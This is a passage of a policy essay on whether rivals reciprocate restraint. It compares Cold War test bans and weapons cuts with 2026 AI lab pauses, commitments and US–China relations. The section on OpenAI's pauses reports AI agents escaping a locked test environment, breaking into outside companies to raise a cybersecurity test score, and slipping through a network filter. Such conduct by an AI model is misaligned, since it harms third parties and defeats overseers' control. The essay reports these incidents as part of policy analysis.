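The clearest difference between the matched and unmatched cases is what the rival wanted. Moscow matched American restraint in 1958, 1963 and 1991, when it already wanted to limit the same weapons or tests. When the rival wanted to keep its programme, no feature of the gesture led it to match the restraint for long.

Neither a clear condition nor visible restraint reliably led the rival to reciprocate. In 1985 Gorbachev asked the United States for something simple and specific and kept extending his offer, but the United States refused. Bush set no condition in 1991, and Gorbachev reciprocated eight days later. Satellites could count American missiles in their silos, yet Soviet factories kept producing more missiles. Visibility did affect how a rival could exploit restraint. The Soviet Union hid its biological programme for years, but it had to break the test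 moratorium openly once it wanted to explode large bombs.

A country could keep a substitute for what it gave up and still have its restraint matched. Soviet commentators pointed to the cruise missile when they dismissed the B-1 cancellation, but the 1963 treaty also left a substitute, because it allowed underground tests. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the nuclear arms race along by making those tests routine, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it only when the White House met their conditions on further testing. A rival may object much less to a substitute that it can use too. Both countries could test underground, but in 1977 the Soviet Union had no air-launched cruise missile of the American kind in service.

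The test ban gives a clearer comparison than any two rows of the table. In September 1961 Khrushchev rejected the Western offer to end all tests that produced fallout, but less than two years later he accepted almost the same terms. By then the Soviet Union had carried out the large tests it wanted, the Berlin crisis had passed its peak, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Compliance was no easier to verify than in 1961, and underground testing was still allowed.

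Both governments were also thinking about other countries. Kennedy hoped that a test ban would slow or isolate China's nuclear programme, and Moscow feared a West German bomb. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to make China look like the only country refusing to cooperate. These reasons had little to do with whether Kennedy had convincingly signalled American aims.

The first step still mattered, because a willing rival was not enough. Khrushchev called for an end to testing in December 1962, but the talks made no progress for about six months. Gorbachev's proposals on short-range weapons stalled for years. In each case, the American step let the Soviet Union reciprocate before the two sides had settled the dispute holding up negotiations. Kennedy left out the tests that needed inspectors, and Bush did not wait for agreement on how to count warheads.

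Both presidents also gave Moscow private notice. Kennedy's staff consulted Soviet officials informally before the speech, whereas Moscow expected Carter to build the B-1 until the eve of his announcement. Advance notice takes little effort and probably helps a rival prepare a reply. But governments are more likely to give notice when they already expect a good reply, so the effect of the notice itself is hard to measure.

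### What the statistics show

Ten cases are too few for statistical analysis, but the superpowers also took thousands of smaller actions toward each other. *Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman 1990) studied relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. It used three events datasets, which list acts such as visits, agreements and threats and score how friendly or hostile each was.

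Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, described great-power behaviour as a fairly stable mixture of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. They used vector autoregression, which predicts each country's behaviour from its own earlier behaviour and that of the others. If past Soviet conduct alone predicts what Moscow does next, routine is the likelier explanation. If Soviet conduct tends to improve after friendly American acts, even allowing for past Soviet conduct, that is evidence of reciprocity. They found reciprocity among the three powers, and relations that improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back".

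Earlier studies disagreed about whether the superpowers and China reciprocated each other's behavior. In a classification reproduced in *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010), four studies found reciprocity to be general, four found none, and the rest found it only between some states. At least two of the four negative studies were about military spending or arms races, which suggests that governments may reciprocate friendly words and visits more readily than decisions not to build weapons. This would also fit the late 1970s, when Soviet diplomats made concessions in the arms talks but weapons production continued as planned.

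Even where researchers find reciprocity, it can be weak. Goldstein's 1995 study of American relations with China, which Crescenzi and colleagues summarise, found that states tend to return less than they receive and mostly continue what they were doing. In his theoretical model, though, a partial response can sustain cooperation almost as well as a full one if two states expect to deal with each other for a long time.

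Some of that apparent weakness could come from the method. Klinenberg, Berman and Klor (2025), in *Timing is Everything*, show that vector autoregression can mislead when countries' response times vary. Suppose Moscow always returned half of an American gesture, but after one, two, three or four months with equal probability. A researcher using monthly data would find a response of only about one-eighth each month, and might conclude that Soviet policy was slow and barely reciprocal. Klinenberg and colleagues prove that the estimate can even have the wrong sign, making a country that returns favours appear to punish them. Their criticism is of the method in general, but it applies to the superpowers, whose responses to restraint took from eight days to more than a year.

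Reciprocity also doesn't guarantee lasting cooperation. In *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001) examined twelve pairs of states. Most of the pairs in long conflicts responded to each other in kind, but often by returning hostility. Lasting improvement required either reciprocity between the two states or a response to American actions, and even then it did not always follow.

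A state can also consistently respond in the opposite way, for instance by becoming more hostile when the other side is friendly. Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997), in *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*, call this bullying and look for it in weekly data from the Bosnian war. Bullying is the nearest statistical equivalent to exploiting restraint. But an events data set would probably have missed the clearest Cold War example, a secret biological weapons programme, because newspapers could not report it.

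### Could the comparison be misleading?

With so few cases, a factor may fit the outcomes by coincidence. If a rival reciprocated three gestures out of ten, a factor present in three cases at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of being present in exactly those three. Such a fit would be good evidence if someone had coded the cases without knowing how each one ended. Nobody can do that for famous episodes, and a historian who knows that Khrushchev signed a treaty will find it easier to believe that he wanted one.

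The best safeguard is evidence that predates the rival's response. Khrushchev's letter came six months before Kennedy's speech, Gorbachev had made his proposals years before Bush's, and Soviet designers had been working on a heavy bomber for ten years when Carter cancelled the B-1. The evidence on the two test halts in 1958 is less clear, because each government wanted to stop when it suited its own test programme.

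The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Most of the failures are in the table because critics of restraint made them famous, and the 1963 and 1991 cases are there because they succeeded, so the proportion of matches doesn't show how often restraint works. Another list might include Khrushchev's troop cuts of the 1950s, which the Eisenhower administration did not answer, or Andropov's promise on anti-satellite weapons, which Congress eventually answered. A Soviet official would probably have drawn up a different one. Crescenzi and colleagues quote the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, who thought détente collapsed partly because each side believed the other was taking advantage of its restraint.

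Governments also choose when to hold back. Kennedy made his promise after receiving Khrushchev's letter, in the same speech that announced talks in Moscow, so the Soviets had partly responded before he made it. If leaders tend to offer restraint when they expect a rival to match it, the successes will make restraint look more effective than it would be against an unwilling rival.

More recently, President Joe Biden's administration promised not to carry out anti-satellite missile tests that leave debris in space. The promise was specific, and other countries could see whether the United States kept it. Scores of them made the same commitment, but by June 2023 Russia and China had not, according to Bunn. This gives some support to the view that clarity and visibility are not enough to make a rival reciprocate, although either country could have refrained from such tests without promising to.

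A sceptic could also say that 1963 and 1991 succeeded because the two sides had already changed their aims, so the gestures did little. This is largely convincing for 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up, its leader needed American support, and Moscow was already pulling back some of the weapons. Bush's speech probably made the Soviet withdrawals faster and larger, but it did not have to win over a hostile government.

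The objection is weaker for 1963. Khrushchev had just refused, more than once, the kind of treaty he signed that summer. Burr and Montford credit secret messages between the leaders, followed by Kennedy's speech, with breaking the deadlock. The superpowers were also still trying to get ahead of each other. Both kept developing nuclear weapons through underground tests, and the Soviet Union began the missile build-up that Americans would complain about for the next twenty years.

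## How have rivals answered restraint in AI so far?

Kennedy and Bush each held back weapons that their own government controlled, and each faced one rival government. In AI, most of the restraint has come from private companies, whose closest rivals include other American companies. Washington has also held back some AI models, but not as a gesture to China. Nearly all the evidence is therefore about how companies respond to one another's restraint.

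The best-documented cases involve OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the competing AI Claude. Both companies train frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time.

### A promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy institute GovAI, describes the central promise as a commitment to pause developing and deploying models if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level. Anthropic later wrote, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that the promise had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

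Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. This is some evidence that a company can lead by example. But a company that publishes such a framework gives up little until one of its models crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how the example might spread. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this explanation, but it is plausible because it relies on competition for staff rather than goodwill from rivals. This pressure probably works better for practices that are easy to copy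 than for a halt in training.

Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected rivals to exploit a pause, not because any had done so.

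The promise resembled a declaratory pledge because Anthropic could withdraw it just by publishing a new version of the policy. The company has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026, so a competitor relying on any version would have to allow for the possibility that the next might change it.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now says it "cannot commit" to unilaterally following its own recommendations for the industry. It has made narrower promises about "highly capable" models, and these depend on its competitors. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a comparable cost, or if it has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

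Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can already make that case, it will wait until it meets their standard.

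These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In other situations, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. This gap is wide. If four competitors were close behind and each had an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, all four would have them only about 41% of the time, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they did. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

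The second promise also differs from Kennedy's in 1963 because Kennedy went first, while Anthropic would wait for its competitors to be careful. If every company made only that promise, none would have to go first.

### OpenAI stops training twice

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment. They had broken into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The company gave safety as its reason, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

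A second escape followed on 20 September. In *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, 吴 (2026) describes how an agent got through a gap in the network filter and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run after two and a half hours. On 25 September the company said it had paused training and evaluation of its newest models. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) explains that the security upgrades made after the first break-in were insufficient.

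OpenAI did not present either pause as an offer to its rivals. It was considering one, however. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. That same month its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. (Alignment means making an AI behave as its developers intend.)

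The restraint was also limited. OpenAI had just released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so heavy that the company temporarily stopped selling new $200 subscriptions. The September pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service that lets other businesses use its models.

Anthropic also slowed down after accidents similar to OpenAI's, but it did so to correct its own failures and would probably have done the same if OpenAI had never paused. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in July and August and disclosed three escapes of its own. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training.

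OpenAI later said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". That may be true, but a pause after an accident is weak evidence of a company's aims, because a careless company might also have to stop. Suppose that 90% of careful companies and 70% of careless ones would pause after such an escape. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that OpenAI was careful should then raise that estimate to only about 56%.

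It is also hard to say what rivals did with the time, because companies keep most of their training plans secret.

### Anthropic delays a model

Anthropic had meanwhile been asking for rules that would bind everyone. On 4 June 2026 it became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had each published proposals for regulation by mid-July. Later that month, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees had signed a joint statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

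In September, Amodei published a three-step plan. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Later that month six AI companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei says the accord encouraged steps similar to Anthropic's first one, so his company's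 example may have had some effect. But evaluators only check what a company is doing, and the accord did not slow anyone down.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no particular incident had caused the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial".

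Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he wants for everyone. This is consistent with what he has said about the danger of stopping alone, although a skeptic could fairly ask how much safety testing can be done in two weeks.

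Amodei called these steps voluntary and unilateral. In return, he asked Congress for a law that would bind his competitors too. He did not offer to stop developing AI, and he considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than OpenAI's pauses are of OpenAI's, because it was not a response to an accident. It may not have hurt Anthropic much, though. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors were apparently not alarmed, although other news may have moved the price. As of 5 December it was too early to know how competitors would respond, since some responses to Cold War restraint took more than a year.

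### A limit for every laboratory

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Pachocki had made the underlying proposal the week before, so they may not have been replying to the essay.

Under the plan described in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had enough safeguards, and the limits would rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules were needed so that careful laboratories would not fall behind. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Carter's condition for the neutron bomb was similarly vague. In their own OpenAI post, *People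 must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. The model assigns a probability to each word that actually comes next. Loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores with his proposal.

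Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He noted that laboratories rarely share such data and said he was "responding in kind" by publishing Anthropic's. This is the clearest case so far of one company matching another's act, because Kaplan named the act he was answering. However, the companies exchanged information, and neither gave up a model or a training run.

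Kaplan was less convinced by loss as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

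Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining alone to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. SALT I had the same weakness, because it capped missiles but not warheads. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of producing AI that acts against human intentions, and Anthropic has found evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model, and so stay under the limit.

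He also suggests tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would be harder to game, but outsiders would need access to a company's internal work to check the effect on research.

The limits are still a proposal for conditional restraint. The two companies disagree about the measure, but so far they have not disagreed about whether laboratories should have common limits. Their discussion is already more specific than Carter's neutron bomb offer.

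### What Washington held back

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it had already released. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

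Neither measure was a gesture to a rival state. Washington was restricting access to American models, and it did not offer the restrictions to Beijing as part of a deal. Export controls are normally meant to keep technology from other countries, so a Chinese official would have had more reason to see the June order as protecting an American lead than as giving one up.

OpenAI limited its release because the government asked, not because Anthropic had withdrawn its models, so the two cases do not show companies matching each other either.

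### The United States and China

Neither government is publicly known to have held back in AI and invited the other to do the same, so there is almost no test of restraint between states on record.

The US and Chinese governments have talked. Amodei praises the White House for taking steps, during a Chinese state visit in September 2026, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline shortly before the 1963 test ban, so this one may be a useful start, but it would not limit what either country builds.

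Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a broader declaration that six governments and ten companies signed on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The declaration contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, so signing it would have been only weak evidence of restraint.

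Chinese press coverage gives a limited idea of how people in China saw the American pauses. Both 吴 and 北京商报 attributed OpenAI's September pause to AI agents getting out of control. Neither report treated it as an offer or discussed whether Chinese developers should also slow down. This was reasonable, since OpenAI had paused for its own safety and had not addressed China. A broadcast report and a newspaper article cannot show what Chinese officials or companies decided in private.

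### Learning from a rival's models

The strongest evidence of how Chinese companies respond to American ones concerns models the Americans released. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial scale" distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

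Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The technique is indeed common, and it is not in itself illegal. But a developer that uses the outputs of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to build a competing model may be breaking those companies' terms, which restrict such use.

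The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of the three was named, and each account suits the side it comes from, because Americans can blame the narrowing gap on copying and Chinese developers can take more of the credit.

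The American companies were not holding back, so distillation isn't evidence that China would exploit American restraint. It does show that a leader can help its followers by releasing a model, much as American biological research before 1969 gave Soviet scientists lines of work to follow. A company that withholds a model may therefore lose sales but deprive its rivals of something to learn from. How much the rivals would lose depends on which account of distillation is right. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, to get closer to today's frontier.

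## When would a rival take AI restraint and give nothing back?

In the Cold War cases, neither superpower matched the other's restraint on a weapon for long unless it also wanted to limit that weapon. The stated goals of Chinese officials and advisers are therefore the best clue to how China would respond to an American slowdown in AI. Most of those who have spoken publicly do not want to slow down.

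After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering meant to preserve American supremacy (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). That month *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that Chinese experts thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. On 2 December Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount".

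Gao made an exception for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which he would restrict. Townhall's opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports a similar American concern: the US treasury secretary named "runaway AI" as one of two risks that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, should discuss. Beijing would therefore probably dismiss a general slowdown or accept it without reciprocating, but would be more likely to match a narrow limit on AI that rewrites its own goals. Chinese advisers may also be more flexible in private than when answering American executives in public.

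### Four kinds of restraint

The table applies the Cold War questions to four steps the United States or its companies might take. The entries are judgements, since states have hardly tried any of them.

| American restraint | What could China see? | How fast could China gain ground? | What might the Americans do instead? | Does China fear the same danger? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
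| Pause a large training run | Announcements and little else | By up to a month for each month of pause, or more if it sped up | Improve algorithms and existing models | Partly | Pocket |
| Withhold a finished model | That the public cannot use it | More slowly, with less to copy | Use the model privately | Partly | Dismiss |
| Keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Very little | Hardly at all | Let AI advise commanders | Yes | A similar promise |
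| Promise not to use AI to threaten China's survival | The promise and any laws behind it | No faster than before | Keep building the AI | Yes, as the possible victim | Dismiss, unless breaking the promise would be costly |

Outsiders would struggle to confirm a training pause. Satellite photographs of a data centre probably cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The public learned of Anthropic's delay from Amodei himself, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.

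A rival may not see withholding a model as restraint. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws, and it gave selected defenders access first. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, objected that this only delayed the spread of the ability to attack. A Chinese official could reasonably have concluded that the Americans were keeping a cyber weapon to themselves.

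How much a rival could gain by cheating varies widely across military uses of AI. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. Neither side could inspect the other's command systems, but neither had much to gain by cheating, and a malfunction could have killed millions in both countries. The agreement may not strictly count as reciprocated restraint, because both might have kept humans in charge anyway.

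It would be much harder to get China to match a promise not to use AI for hacking, because a government has little reason to give up a tool that it already finds useful and can deny using. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets in 2025. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded.

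### Where the Cold War comparison breaks down

Unlike nuclear weapons, the leading AI models belong to private companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one paused for six months, another would take the lead, and China would be almost as far behind the United States as before. This makes a single company's pause safer for the country, but it also gives Beijing almost no American restraint to match.

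Beijing may still blame Washington for what American AI companies do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Software progress is also harder to see than a nuclear explosion, so a rival can more easily exploit restraint in secret. Patell and Guest explain that a state would have to check both what a rival's known systems can do and whether it is hiding others. Dodge and Hochberg add that the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and that inspectors have nothing to count.

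China's openness reduces this problem a little. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Americans can download these models and measure how fast they are improving. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, testers quickly found that it beat the best public American models at one kind of programming (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). But companies choose what to publish, so these releases would not reveal a secret project.

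A leader can slow its followers by withholding its models, because followers learn from released models. The research group Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can make up for several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. But withholding models is a weak signal of restraint, since a company or country that wanted to keep an advantage would do it too.

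A country also gives up more by holding back on AI than by holding back on weapons. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) that a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, while a country that gives up frontier AI also loses new medicines and economic growth. Both sides will therefore be more reluctant to hold back, although restraint that requires such a large sacrifice should be more convincing.

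The best reason to expect a rival to match the leader's restraint is that an AI that escaped human control could harm both countries, whoever built it. A rival that believed in this danger would have its own reason to slow down. The leader might also benefit from restraint that the rival did not match, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons. However, a careless rival could still cause an accident while the leader was paused.

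Amodei expects China to limit its AI because AI threatens the Communist Party, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). If he is right, China might slow down regardless of what the United States did. That would make an American pause less risky, but China would not be reciprocating it.

### A six-month pause, worked through

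Suppose every American frontier company pauses for six months and makes no progress. They start nine months ahead, meaning Chinese developers would need nine months at their normal pace to reach the present American level. After the pause, both sides advance at the same speed as before. If the Chinese developers work at *r* times their normal pace during the pause, the remaining American lead is 9 − 6*r* months.

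| Chinese response | Chinese pace during the pause (*r*) | Result after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Match: stop as well | 0 | The United States leads by 9 months |
| Pocket: carry on as planned | 1 | The United States leads by 3 months |
| Exploit: work twice as fast | 2 | China leads by 3 months |

China would have to work at 1.5 times its usual pace (9 ÷ 6) for six months to draw level.

Chinese companies would find it difficult to catch up. Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it as two of the leading Chinese developers together. American export controls also make it hard for Chinese companies to buy many more advanced chips quickly. But catching up is easier than leading, because the follower already knows which ideas worked.

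The size of the lead is a bigger uncertainty. Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind in spring 2026. If the lead is seven months, the break-even pace falls to about 1.17. If it is four, China would finish two months ahead by carrying on as planned. These estimates come from released models, and both countries have others that the public cannot test.

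The answer also changes if the pause is partial. If American researchers kept improving their algorithms and made half their usual progress, an unreciprocated pause would leave them six months ahead instead of three, and China would have to double its pace to catch up. Beijing could then reasonably say that the Americans had hardly paused.

An American pause might slow China down too, by depriving it of new models to copy. If a third of China's usual progress came from copying and that copying stopped, an unreciprocated pause would leave the American lead at five months. But China, starting nine months behind, would still have plenty of better American models to learn from, so the effect would probably be small in the first few months unless the companies also withdrew models they had already released.

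The risk also depends on how quickly the United States could discover that China was exploiting the pause. If China doubled its pace on the first day, the American lead would last four and a half months. The United States could limit the risk by reviewing the pause every two months, if it could tell what Chinese developers were doing.

The pause could be worthwhile even if China gave nothing back. Suppose it would cut the chance of a disastrous accident from 10% to 6%, and that American leaders consider losing the lead half as bad as the accident. The pause is then worthwhile if it adds less than eight percentage points to the chance of losing the lead. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from a Washington think tank that favours heavy investment in AI, offers some support for accepting a smaller lead. It says that, from the standpoint of a restrained foreign policy, a gap between great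 powers matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security.

### Promising not to use a lead

Patell and Guest study restraint in *using* AI, which leaves the United States free to build it. They imagine that the United States might one day have AI powerful enough to let it destroy another state's independence at little risk to itself. They are not sure this is possible, but a rival that believed it was possible might attack first. They ask how the United States could persuade the rival that it would never use AI this way. The promise could succeed even if the rival made no such promise in return, because the purpose is to prevent a war. If China kept building its own AI and did not attack, the United States would have got what it wanted.

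They consider four kinds of costly signal, a classification they take from the political scientist Kai Quek.

- *Tying hands* means accepting a cost that falls due only if the state breaks its promise, such as public anger at a president who goes back on it.
- A *sunk cost* is one that the state pays immediately, whatever it does later.
- An *instalment cost* falls due in the future, whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a foreign base.
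- A *reducible cost* is one that the state pays immediately but can recover by keeping its promise, like a deposit.

Signals that rely on sunk or instalment costs can't show China that the United States is restrained in this case. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each side would lose 10 in a war, and that dominating China would be worth 100 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 110, because it would avoid the war and then dominate China, so it could send any signal that a restrained government could. The opposite is true in Kydd's model, where an advantage seeker that holds back gives up a gain instead of only delaying it.

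Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they penalize a country for breaking its promise, but in this example the penalty would have to be at least 100. A coming shift in power makes a large enough penalty hard to arrange. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer, and that country might no longer care about its reputation abroad.

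Another problem is that the next president might not share this one's intentions. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival stays at peace only if the chance of such a change is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If those losses were 10 and 50, the limit would be 20%. With a 12% chance of a change at each presidential election, the risk would pass that limit after two elections, reaching about 23%.

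Patell and Guest's more practical proposals are meant to make a promise harder and more embarrassing to break. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how an AI should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike and on closer oversight of secret weapons programmes. Patell and Guest warn that some of these steps could backfire, because new rules for AI weapons might suggest that such weapons were close.

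They also describe more speculative measures. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could also build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks, or systems that automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike. Either would require solving hard technical problems, and the authors think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to such measures today.

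Patell and Guest conclude that it would be difficult to fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain such power and abuse it. Real rivals are less certain, so a few imperfect measures might be enough to keep them from attacking. This seems right, but the same measures would do much less to persuade China to slow its own AI development.

### Should the leader move first?

The leader has the most room to slow down, and its progress frightens the follower. If China is racing mainly because it fears American domination, an American pause would remove much of China's reason to race and consider a preventive attack. A unilateral first step can also get around a stalled negotiation, as Kennedy's did in 1963.

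Amodei has nonetheless said the American industry should not pause alone, according to The Express Tribune. He thinks a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two and that the United States should seek one, but he called the chance of China joining "very low". China also has motives other than fear, since its companies want customers and its government wants economic growth. No Chinese leader is publicly known to have sent anything like the letter Khrushchev sent Kennedy before Kennedy's speech. The case for going first is therefore stronger for short delays that improve safety even if nobody follows than for a long pause that depends on China reciprocating.

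Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would exploit any agreed limits. In their view, American companies would obey the rules because courts enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compare this to Soviet cheating on arms control. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and develop AI as fast as possible.

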